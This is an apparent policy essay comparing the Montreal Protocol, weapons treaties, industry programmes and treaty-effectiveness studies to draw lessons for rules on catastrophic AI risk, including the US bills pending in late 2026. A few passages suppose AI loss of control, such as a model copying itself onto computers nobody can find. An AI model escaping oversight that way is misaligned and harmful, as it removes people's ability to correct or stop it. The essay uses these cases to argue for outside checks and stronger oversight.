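The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances high above Antarctica have fallen since about 2000 by about a third relative to the time before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed in place.

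Individual years are a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the difference mainly to unusual weather and estimates that the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

The Montreal Protocol's limits exempt feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, and this may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are far higher than assumed. These emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In 2025, the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks.

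### Whether substitutes explain the success

Skeptics can argue that CFCs were an easy case. A few companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, earned only a small part of its revenue from them and could expect to profit from patented substitutes. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and expected the benefits of a global phase-out to far exceed the costs. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts many countries made before the Protocol's limits took effect looked like what each would have done voluntarily.

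This explains a lot about why rich countries signed and complied early, but it explains less convincingly where the substitutes came from. DuPont had wound down its research on them around 1980, when new American rules began to look unlikely, and in 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market. The new chemicals cost more, so a company that switched alone would have lost customers. Binding limits with dates removed that risk. Some of the early cuts may also have been preparation for limits that everyone expected.

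The argument also does not explain the behaviour of countries with little to gain from a quick phase-out. China and India joined after the fund was set up, and Russia closed its factories after others paid. The CFC-11 episode is further evidence against it, because foam makers went back to the banned gas to save money even though substitutes had been on sale for years.

Legal form therefore plausibly explains part of the speed and reach of the phase-out, though probably not the leading producers' decision to begin one. It is impossible to say how much each dimension contributed, because stringency, funding and delegation all increased within about five years, as the parties tightened the limits, created the fund and set up the committee. The Vienna Convention had little direct effect on emissions. It entered into force in 1988, a year after governments had signed the Protocol.

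### Which mechanisms could carry over to AI

The adjustment procedure is the Montreal Protocol's easiest feature to copy. A legislature or treaty could fix the duty and let a later decision, based on expert advice, change the technical limit, which would suit compute thresholds because they go out of date. The Protocol also shows how far this power should extend, since its parties can use it to tighten a limit but not to add a new substance. But a review every four years would be far too slow for AI. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold would be sixteen times too high by the first review.

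Independent measurement would only partly carry over to AI, because AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which outsiders can sample. Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's help and compare the results with what the company reported, much as scientists compared atmospheric measurements with national reports. They can't do this with a model that a company uses only internally. Testing a released model is also less reliable than measuring CFCs with a well-placed instrument, because a test may miss an ability the model has.

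The effect of trade restrictions depends on which states join. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after states accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it, so a country outside it lost access to most of the market. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and a group of countries that controlled the supply could refuse to sell to developers in states that rejected common safety rules. The group would need to include the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking equipment, or it would have little to withhold.

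## Which combinations changed behaviour

We can't tell from the ozone regime's history which of its features mattered most, but comparing it with the other cases helps a little. In the table below, stringency is a rough judgement of how much each rule required. "None shown" means nobody has found good evidence of a change, which is weaker than evidence that nothing changed.

| Commitment | Profile | Stringency | Who can observe a breach | Consequence | Behaviour change |
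| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI commitments* | | | | | |
| White House commitments, 2023 | [-,p,-] | Low to moderate | Outsiders, if companies publish enough | Criticism | None shown; no baseline |
| Bletchley, Paris Call, US–China understanding | [-,-,-] | Low | Almost nobody | Criticism | None shown |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | [-,p,-] | Low to moderate | Anyone, for the framework deadline | Criticism | Five more companies published frameworks |
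| Anthropic's promise to pause | [-,p,-] | High | Anyone, for changes to the text; Anthropic, for test results | Loss of trust | Better weapons filters, by Anthropic's account; promise withdrawn |
| White House Accord, December 2026 | [-,p,-] | Low | The company and its auditor | Criticism | Too early to tell |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | [O,-,D] | High | The US government | Criminal penalties | Two models withdrawn |
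| SB 53's duty to follow a framework | [O,p,D] | Set by the company | Mainly insiders; the attorney general, with a subpoena | Fine of up to $1 million | Little so far |
| EU AI Act with the Code | [O,p,D] | Moderate to high | The AI Office, mostly from company documents | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; recall of a model | One notable incident report; otherwise too early |
| *Industry and financial programmes* | | | | | |
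| Responsible Care before 2005 | [-,p,-] | Low | The company itself | Expulsion, never used for this | No cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | [-,p,d] | Low | Auditors, for procedures | Loss of certificate | None shown |
| INPO | [-,p,d] | High | Expert inspectors | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, the regulator | Large safety gains; cause unproven |
| FATF | [-,p,d] | High | Evaluators, for laws more than practice | Public list that banks act on | Faster legislation; practice lags |
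| *Treaties* | | | | | |
| Biological weapons | [O,p,-] | High | Nobody with a right of entry | Complaint to the Security Council | Little shown; the Soviet programme grew |
| Chemical weapons | [O,P,D] | High | OPCW inspectors | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN | Declared stockpiles destroyed; small hidden amounts missed |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | [O,-,-] | Low | Nobody, as it set no limits | Criticism | Little direct effect |
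| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | [O,P,-] | Moderate | The secretariat, from governments' reports | No agreed procedure | Early cuts; cause disputed |
| Montreal Protocol since the early 1990s | [O,P,d] | High | The same, plus scientists who sample the air | Conditions on aid; possible loss of rights | Near-total phase-out, partly due to the treaty |

### Pairs that differ mainly on one dimension

The best comparison for judging the effect of precision is between two clauses of the Seoul commitments. The exact deadline for safety frameworks seems to have worked, while the promise to report on models was too vague to settle the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither clause had legal force or a monitor. But publishing a document is easy, and Anthropic withdrew its fairly exact promise to pause training, which could have cost the company a great deal. Exact wording may be enough if a promise is easy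 to keep and anyone can see whether the company kept it.

The clearest comparison for delegation is Responsible Care before and after 2005, when the programme added outside auditors but otherwise stayed much the same. Researchers found no measurable change in emissions or accidents. The chemical and biological weapons treaties suggest that delegation can matter. Many of the same states gave up both kinds of weapon, but inspectors verified the destruction of large stockpiles only under the chemical treaty, which provided for inspections. This comparison is weaker because the chemical treaty is also more precise and chemical arsenals are easier to find. The two results are still compatible because, unlike Responsible Care's auditors, the OPCW's inspectors measured what the rule was meant to reduce.

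Few pairs of cases isolate the effect of obligation. In the summer of 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models but only asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and OpenAI seems to have complied. The legal difference had little visible effect on the outcome. But the controls on Anthropic gave OpenAI a reason to agree, so the comparison is better evidence of the government's power than of how well voluntary requests work.

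A profile alone is a poor predictor of results, since Responsible Care after 2005, INPO and the FATF are all rated [-,p,d] but had very different results. These comparisons also rely on a few well-known cases in which several things usually changed at once. Statistical studies of many agreements can separate the causes somewhat better.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, led a team that in 2022 published the first systematic review of research on whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies into an overall estimate, using a meta-analysis.

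Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, with studies linking it to more child labour. Other studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less child labour, although reducing it was not one of the agreement's aims.

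The team compared four features that negotiators can put into treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only the enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results.

This is important evidence against relying on disclosure alone, but it has limits. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one. The review also covers only treaties with existing evaluations, out of more than 250,000 treaties in existence. Those evaluations are open to dispute, especially on human rights. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties*, a review of that research, reports that large statistical studies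 found little or no effect but used controversial methods, and that case studies tend to be more positive.

Observation may still be useful despite the result on transparency, because treaty transparency often means governments reporting on themselves. Parties to the Montreal Protocol do this, and their reports missed the illegal CFC-11 that independent scientists found in the air.

The timing of the effects is also hard to interpret. Studies found the largest effects when measuring from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the treaty's entry into legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing influence governments more than the later legal process does. But a government that has already decided to change course may also choose that moment to sign, which would produce much the same data.

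### Binding and non-binding river agreements

Hoffman's team studied only treaties, which are all binding, so it couldn't test whether legal force matters. Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, tested this for river pollution that crosses European borders. The upstream country would pay for the cleanup, while the downstream country would get much of the benefit, so goodwill alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

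The researchers measured how much oxygen microbes use up in five days as they break down organic waste, much of it from sewage. Their main analysis covers 1990 to 2007 and includes 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements. They compared changes in each river with changes in other rivers over the same years, including rivers without an agreement. A general improvement across Europe therefore didn't count in an agreement's favour.

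After allowing for income, trade, democracy and EU membership, the study found that a binding agreement lowered oxygen demand by about a quarter. The estimated effect of non-binding agreements was almost exactly zero, and the margin of error makes an improvement of more than about 10 percent unlikely.

Köppel and Sprinz also rated the agreements for precision and delegation. Binding agreements with high ratings lowered oxygen demand by about 30 percent, and those with low ratings by about 17 percent. They conclude that the full combination works best, but their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence for binding agreements in general:

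- The gap between 30 and 17 percent is well within the margin of error.
- Their measure of precision includes how demanding the obligations were, so it mixes precision with stringency.
- All the binding agreements with high ratings were in the Danube basin. Outside it, the simple comparison still favoured binding agreements, but the more detailed one found no clear effect of any type.
- The full combination appeared to make rivers dirtier when they allowed for the building of water treatment plants. They blame missing data, which cost them nearly half their observations. Treatment plants are also one of the main ways an agreement could clean a river, so allowing for them may hide part of its effect.

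An earlier study by Conte Grand offers some support for precision. It used worldwide data from 1979 to 1990 and found that more specific water treaties did more to improve the quality of international rivers.

### The case for non-binding declarations

Case studies of European pollution make non-binding promises look better. Two cases in the main collection, *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (eds. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998), compare binding and non-binding promises about the same pollution. Raustiala (2000) summarises both cases in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*.

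Governments around the North Sea adopted both binding agreements and non-binding declarations. The declarations were much more ambitious and set percentage cuts for major pollutants, which made progress easy to assess. Governments reviewed that progress together, often at a high political level, and later turned some of the declarations into binding rules. A binding 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides required countries only to freeze their emissions at the 1987 level. A smaller group also made a non-binding promise to cut theirs by 30 percent, and case studies suggest that this promise led to regulation that would probably not have happened otherwise.

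Raustiala argues that governments worry about breaking the law, so they write binding targets they are sure to meet. Non-binding targets let them aim higher when they don't yet know what they can achieve. These targets seem to work best with clear goals and regular, high-level review, and perhaps only among liberal democracies, which are used to outside scrutiny. He acknowledges that these conclusions depend heavily on judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

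The North Sea promises also let countries limit their own obligations. The costly rules on nutrient pollution applied only to waters flowing into sensitive areas, and each country decided which areas were sensitive. Norway's parliament counted the country's whole coastline as sensitive, while Britain declared that its North Sea coast had no sensitive areas, according to *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997), a commentary from the same research project.

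Research since then has mostly favoured harder rules. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad returned to the North Sea and air pollution, and added fisheries subsidies, in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006). They agreed that governments accept more ambitious goals when the goals are non-binding, though mainly because governments can then choose more freely who takes part and which sectors to cover. But most of their evidence showed that governments carried out binding rules better, partly because of stricter verification and review, which governments could also add to non-binding agreements.

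A later study, *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, compared the 1988 nitrogen oxides protocol with an EU directive on air pollution. Both were binding, but only the EU had strong enforcement powers. When the researchers accounted for the directive, they found that it was responsible for the protocol's apparent effect on emissions. This also casts some doubt on the effect of the 30 percent promise, since several countries that made it were EU members.

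Non-binding rules without strong review have done poorly elsewhere. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries needed. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that four years later, most of the experts and officials interviewed in four high-income countries saw no significant policy change because of the code.

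These studies suggest that a non-binding promise can be a good way to discover what is achievable, and that binding rules are better at achieving it. The river study and the North Sea cases disagree less than they seem to, because the North Sea declarations were probably very unlike most non-binding agreements. The declarations set exact targets, and ministers had to explain themselves to one another.

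### Whether parties comply because they promise little

All of this evidence is open to the objection that governments choose what to promise, so they may keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras make few mistakes even after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, though the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

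International whaling limits were an extreme case. Raustiala notes that, for most of the limits' history, governments set the total catch at roughly what the whaling industry wanted. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, although it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures.

Downs and colleagues use a model of a tariff agreement to show why harder promises need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. Larger cuts benefit both, but the gain from cheating grows faster than those benefits. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country suspends the agreement. In their example, a suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even a permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a penalty strong enough for a modest promise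 may be too weak for a demanding one.

They were responding to what they called the managerial school, whose best-known members were Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On compliance* (1993), the Chayeses doubted that counting cases could establish how often states comply in general. They believed states usually intend to keep their promises, and traced most breaches to ambiguous treaties, a lack of money or skill, and social or economic changes that take time to deal with. They recommended clearer rules, better ways to resolve disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They thought sanctions cost too much, worked mainly against weak countries, and could set off a cycle of retaliation.

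Each view explains some of the cases. The managerial view fits Russia's late CFC phase-out and perhaps OpenAI's silence about RubyGems, but not the Soviet biological weapons programme or the foam makers' return to CFC-11, which were deliberate. Even the success of the chemical weapons treaty partly fits the objection, since states gave up weapons they no longer valued much. That may be why the OPCW could manage with weak penalties.

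The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution is another problem for the managerial view. Its language is clear, its parties had adequate time to comply, and statistical tests found no sign that countries with more political capacity complied better. Victor, who co-edited the collection that made non-binding promises look good, also considered the evidence for soft enforcement misleading in *Enforcing International Law* and thought it did not apply to global warming.

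Help and clarification therefore make sense when a party wants to comply but can't or doesn't know how, but they do little when a party gains from a breach. Anthropic's pause commitment fits the tariff model well because it required a large sacrifice and the only penalty for breaking it was embarrassment.

### How selection can look like an effect

Parties also choose whether to sign. Suppose 40 of 100 countries can easily let money flow freely across their borders. All 40 sign a treaty promising to do so, and 38 keep the promise. Of the other 60, only 20 let money flow freely. The rate is 95 percent among signatories and 33 percent among the rest, and this gap could exist even if the treaty changed nobody's behaviour.

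Political scientists have argued over a real version of this example. Members that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Many members put off accepting this duty for decades, so researchers could compare signatories with non-signatories.

Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that countries that had accepted a legal duty not to restrict payments were less likely to restrict them, even after accounting for their economic circumstances. She attributed this largely to reputation, because a government that broke a legal promise would alarm investors and other governments.

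Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the Fund had advised members to accept Article VIII only after removing their restrictions and making sure they wouldn't soon need them again. Countries that accepted it were therefore unusually likely to comply anyway. Some of the reasons, such as a government's private commitment to open markets, don't appear in economic statistics. Von Stein used a statistical model that tried to account for these hidden differences, and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

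Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year that a treaty can both attract countries likely to comply and make them comply more. They criticised the assumptions in von Stein's model and still found an effect when they instead matched signatories with similar non-signatories. But matching works only on characteristics that researchers can observe, so it can't fully answer an objection about unobserved ones. Whether a treaty appears to work can therefore depend on the choice of method, even with decades of data on one clearly defined rule.

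Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Responsible Care's members started out dirtier than other companies, so a simple comparison would have been biased against the programme. Among AI companies, selection may partly explain why the first White House signatories outscored the second group.

### The pattern that survives

The most credible changes in costly behaviour happened when a party had to do something specific, others could check this without relying on its word, and it stood to lose something it cared about if it didn't comply. INPO and the FATF show that the body doing the checking doesn't have to impose the loss itself. Legal obligation helps, but the biological weapons treaty shows that it isn't enough, and the FATF shows that it isn't always necessary.

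We can be fairly confident that a promise nobody can check will not hold a party that has strong reasons to break it. The Soviet programme is the clearest example, and few people on either side of the enforcement debate would dispute the point. The evidence that consequences matter is also fairly good, since it comes from sources as different as Hoffman's review, the EU directive and the FATF's effect on legislation. But treaties don't get enforcement mechanisms at random, and the states that accept them may be the ones that already plan to comply.

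There is much less evidence on how much obligation, precision and delegation each contribute. The river study is the most direct test of obligation, but it covers only one type of pollution on one continent. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of precision from that of stringency. The table contains famous successes and disasters, which are not a fair sample of commitments. It is a reasonable basis for deciding what to look for in a new rule, but not for predicting how well the rule will work.

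### From states to companies

Most of this research is about states, but enforcement should be easier against companies. States often have to punish one another by withdrawing from a bargain, which hurts both sides, while a regulator can fine a company or take its product off the market with little harm to itself. The Chayeses' warning that sanctions fall mainly on the weak applies less to a company under a capable government, though a few AI companies may become important enough that governments hesitate to punish them.

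The case for soft commitments probably transfers less well to AI companies. The North Sea declarations worked partly because parliaments, voters and campaigners could hold governments to them. An AI company's employees, customers and investors can apply some of the same pressure, but they can't vote out the management over a broken safety promise unless they own enough shares.

Some of the managerial explanations fit large AI companies better than others. These companies rarely lack money, so a fund like the ozone fund would do little for them. They may lack the knowledge to comply, because nobody has reliable tests for some dangerous abilities. Clearer rules and shared research could then help more than fines. But a company can also use scientific uncertainty as an excuse, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it really lacks the knowledge.

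There is little direct evidence on companies, but it points the same way. The promise of a better reputation did not make chemical manufacturers cut their pollution. Nuclear utilities and Anthropic faced heavier penalties and changed more, though how much INPO contributed to the utilities' change is unproven. None of these cases shows what a frontier developer would do if a rule threatened its lead over its rivals for years, which is when a rule against catastrophic risk would matter most.

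## Designing rules against catastrophic AI risk

In most of the historical cases, people could repair part of the damage after they discovered a breach. After scientists traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China, most of the excess emissions stopped and the ozone layer kept recovering. Such repair would be impossible after some AI disasters. If a model helps someone release an engineered virus, or copies itself onto computers that nobody can find, a regulator who proves the breach a year later can punish the company but not undo the harm.

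### Why penalties after the event are not enough

Suppose a company can release a model four weeks early by skipping its safety tests, and that each week is worth $50 million to it, for a total gain of $200 million. Suppose also that the authorities have a 50 percent chance of proving the breach. The company's size and the odds of a disaster in the table are also assumptions, but the limits on fines come from real laws and bills.

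| What the company risks | Most it could pay | Chance of paying | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's fine of up to $1 million for one violation | $1 million | 50% | $0.5 million |
| A fine of up to $1 million a day for 28 days | $28 million | 50% | $14 million |
| An EU fine of up to 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 50% | $300 million |
| Damages after a disaster, for a company worth $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million |

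Under SB 53, the company gains 400 times as much from releasing early as it expects to pay in penalties. Of the four penalties, only the European fine exceeds that gain.

The last row assumes that skipping the tests adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion, five times the company's gain. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected cost is $100 million, even if the courts always trace the disaster to its source. Even with unlimited liability, it would be better off releasing the model early. The economist Steven Shavell gave this as a general reason for safety regulation in 1984. He also argued that liability has an advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, as they often do. AI developers do know more, so a regulator would need a way to learn what they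 know.

The calculation shows how little some legal penalties add to a company's concern for its reputation and its staff's desire not to cause a disaster. It is not a forecast, because it leaves out those motives. Larger fines would help against a company that breaks a rule on purpose, but not against one that doesn't know what its model is doing, as happened with OpenAI during the Hugging Face break-in. To prevent that kind of harm, someone outside the company needs the authority to inspect or stop the work beforehand.

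Stopping a safe model has a cost too. On the same figures, a four-week hold costs the company $200 million, so it is worthwhile only if it removes more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. Counting what customers lose by waiting would raise that threshold. Nobody can estimate such small chances well, so an official with the power to stop a model would have to rely heavily on judgement.

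### Keeping thresholds up to date

Fixed numbers go out of date, as may already have happened with California's compute threshold. A vague phrase such as "unacceptable risk" avoids this problem, but each company can interpret it in its own favour.

One remedy is to let an agency update the number, much as the ozone parties adjust their limits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the version of the federal FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would have allowed a new Commerce Department official to raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising the threshold would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper, but the official would need to lower it if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. ARI recommends that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed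 cycle and eventually switch to a definition based on what models can do.

Another remedy is to drop the number and require a safety case. The developer explains in writing why a particular model is safe enough, and can't go ahead until an outsider accepts the explanation. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The approach puts the burden on the company, which has to address new dangers even if no regulator has thought of them. But it relies on a competent and sceptical reviewer. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that its safety case, which an independent adviser had signed off, was full of errors, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

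The judge also needs a reasonable standard. The standard in the July FRONTIER Act was whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could use that test to justify almost any risk.

A law can also use several triggers, such as training compute, spending, test results and past incidents, and cover any model that meets one of them. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would fall below California's threshold, but a high score on a hacking test would still bring it under such a law. If three triggers each missed one dangerous model in five, and the misses were unrelated, only 1 in 125 would escape all three. In practice the share would be higher because the misses would overlap. A more efficient training method, for example, reduces both compute and spending. Drafters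 often join their criteria with "and", which narrows coverage. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

These remedies work best together. Rules can set several broad triggers for closer review, which an agency can update. The regulator can then use a safety argument to decide what happens to each model selected for review. Triggers alone would catch many harmless models, and a regulator that demanded a full safety argument for every model would soon fall behind.

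### What an outside assessor needs

ARI separates checking whether a company follows its safety framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Under its plan, private firms could eventually do much of the checking, but the government would always judge adequacy. This division is sensible because a company can follow its framework even if the framework is poor.

Either job requires access to unreleased models, internal records and the people who ran the tests. The July FRONTIER Act would have let assessors see unredacted material at any time. METR saw sensitive evidence at Anthropic, but only because the company invited it.

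The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for testing before release is only as strong as the agency behind it. That agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, which would need enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. The July bill created a new official but included neither provision. An agency without enough staff will have to approve models it hasn't properly examined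 or delay all of them.

To keep private assessors independent, ARI would have developers pay the assessors' fees into a fund that the regulator runs. It would also cap the share of an assessor's income that can come from one developer, rotate assessors between companies, and restrict job moves from assessors to developers. These measures deal with most of the problems in the White House Accord's audit clause.

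Government examiners can also become too friendly with the companies they examine. ARI wants a standing team at each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. But a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Examiners who work inside a company depend on its staff for information and may hope for a job there. Rotating examiners helps, but each new examiner has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

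An assessor with the power to stop a model can also be too strict. The public will blame an official who approves a dangerous model, but few people will notice if the official delays a useful one. Officials might also favour some companies for political reasons. The July FRONTIER Act tried to limit both problems. An emergency order had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order lasted at most 45 days, and a final one lasted 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. In the example above, that comes to $280 million over four weeks, which is more than the company would gain, and a public release would be very hard to hide.

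### Promises that bind only if rivals accept them

Companies usually cite competition as their reason for not promising more. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend partly on what its rivals do, but Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions apply. A stronger version would be an agreement that takes effect only once every leading developer has accepted it, so no company has to commit first. There is some demand for this. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

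It is much harder to see whether a rival is complying with a commitment than whether it has signed one. An outside monitor could inspect each company's training records and computer use, then protect trade secrets by telling the others only whether the company had stayed within the agreed limit. A limit on research into better training methods would be far harder to check than one on large training runs, because such research can look like ordinary programming.

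The monitor would also have to detect cheating quickly. If detection takes six months, and a six-month lead is enough to win the market, honest companies gain little from being free to resume. They would need a penalty for cheating as well as a release from their promises.

American competition law makes private agreements of this kind risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait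 for one.

Public statements alone are usually weak evidence of an agreement, because American courts require more than similar behaviour by competitors. But a signed promise to slow down together would give courts the evidence they need. A good motive might not make the promise legal, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

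In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill that would let developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Companies could use it to warn one another about attempts to copy their models, but it doesn't obviously cover an agreement to slow training.

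A statute avoids most of the antitrust risk of a coordinated slowdown. Companies do not form an agreement with one another by obeying the same law, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation. Legal obligation may therefore be the only form of commitment to a slowdown that companies can safely accept, as well as the firmest.

### The three bills before Congress

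In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI and had passed none of them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The profiles below rate each proposal as if Congress had passed it.

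| Bill | Profile | Who tests | Gap it would close | Gap it would leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | [O,p,D] | Independent verifiers | No outside checks under SB 53 | Companies still set their own safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | [O,p,D] | Independent verifiers | Release holds without a published legal basis | Accidents before release, unless approval also covers internal use |
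| SAFE AI Act | [O,-,D], then [O,p,D] once the agency writes standards | Government staff inside companies | No adequate standards or checks on internal models | Most of it starts after 18 months |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version would have closed several gaps in SB 53. It counted any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, apparently without requiring an injury, so developers would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. It also made its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, which would have ended unexplained holds on those grounds.

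But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that that version also overrode state laws on frontier safety and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion had to hire a verifier, so a smaller company with a dangerous model would not have faced the strongest check. The November revision does not override stronger state laws. However, Hashim and colleagues report that it contains no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could find a company's plan weak but be unable to cite a federal rule that the plan broke.

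The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The Act would differ considerably from current practice if its criteria were public and courts could review refusals. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that a law should require them everywhere. Monitors could notice trouble during training, before any check at release.

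The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test models against government standards before a company used them internally and before release. Before this bill appeared, ARI complained that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That was true of the state laws, though a little unfair to the EU's AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would introduce such a requirement.

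CAISI could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. All covered American developers would face the same limit at once, so they wouldn't need an agreement with each other that might break competition law. But foreign developers might not face that limit. CAISI would also first need a way to measure capability growth that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

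The bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Commenting on an earlier blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that liability would give the blueprint's other duties consequences, but that nobody had yet turned the principle into a workable standard. Even under a good standard, a company could pay only so much in damages.

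The SAFE AI Act's largest weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but if the bill became law in January 2027, most of its other measures would start in July 2028. Hiring evaluators and writing standards may take that long, but the Secretary would at first have to decide on emergency orders without the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence. Congress could shorten the gap by starting inspections and incident reports before the full standards were ready.

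All three bills have the same profile as SB 53, although some would do much more than others to prevent a disaster. The profile records that a public body has authority, but not whether that body can act before harm occurs or has staff who understand the model.

### The UN Secretary-General's proposal

American laws can't determine what developers in other countries do. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

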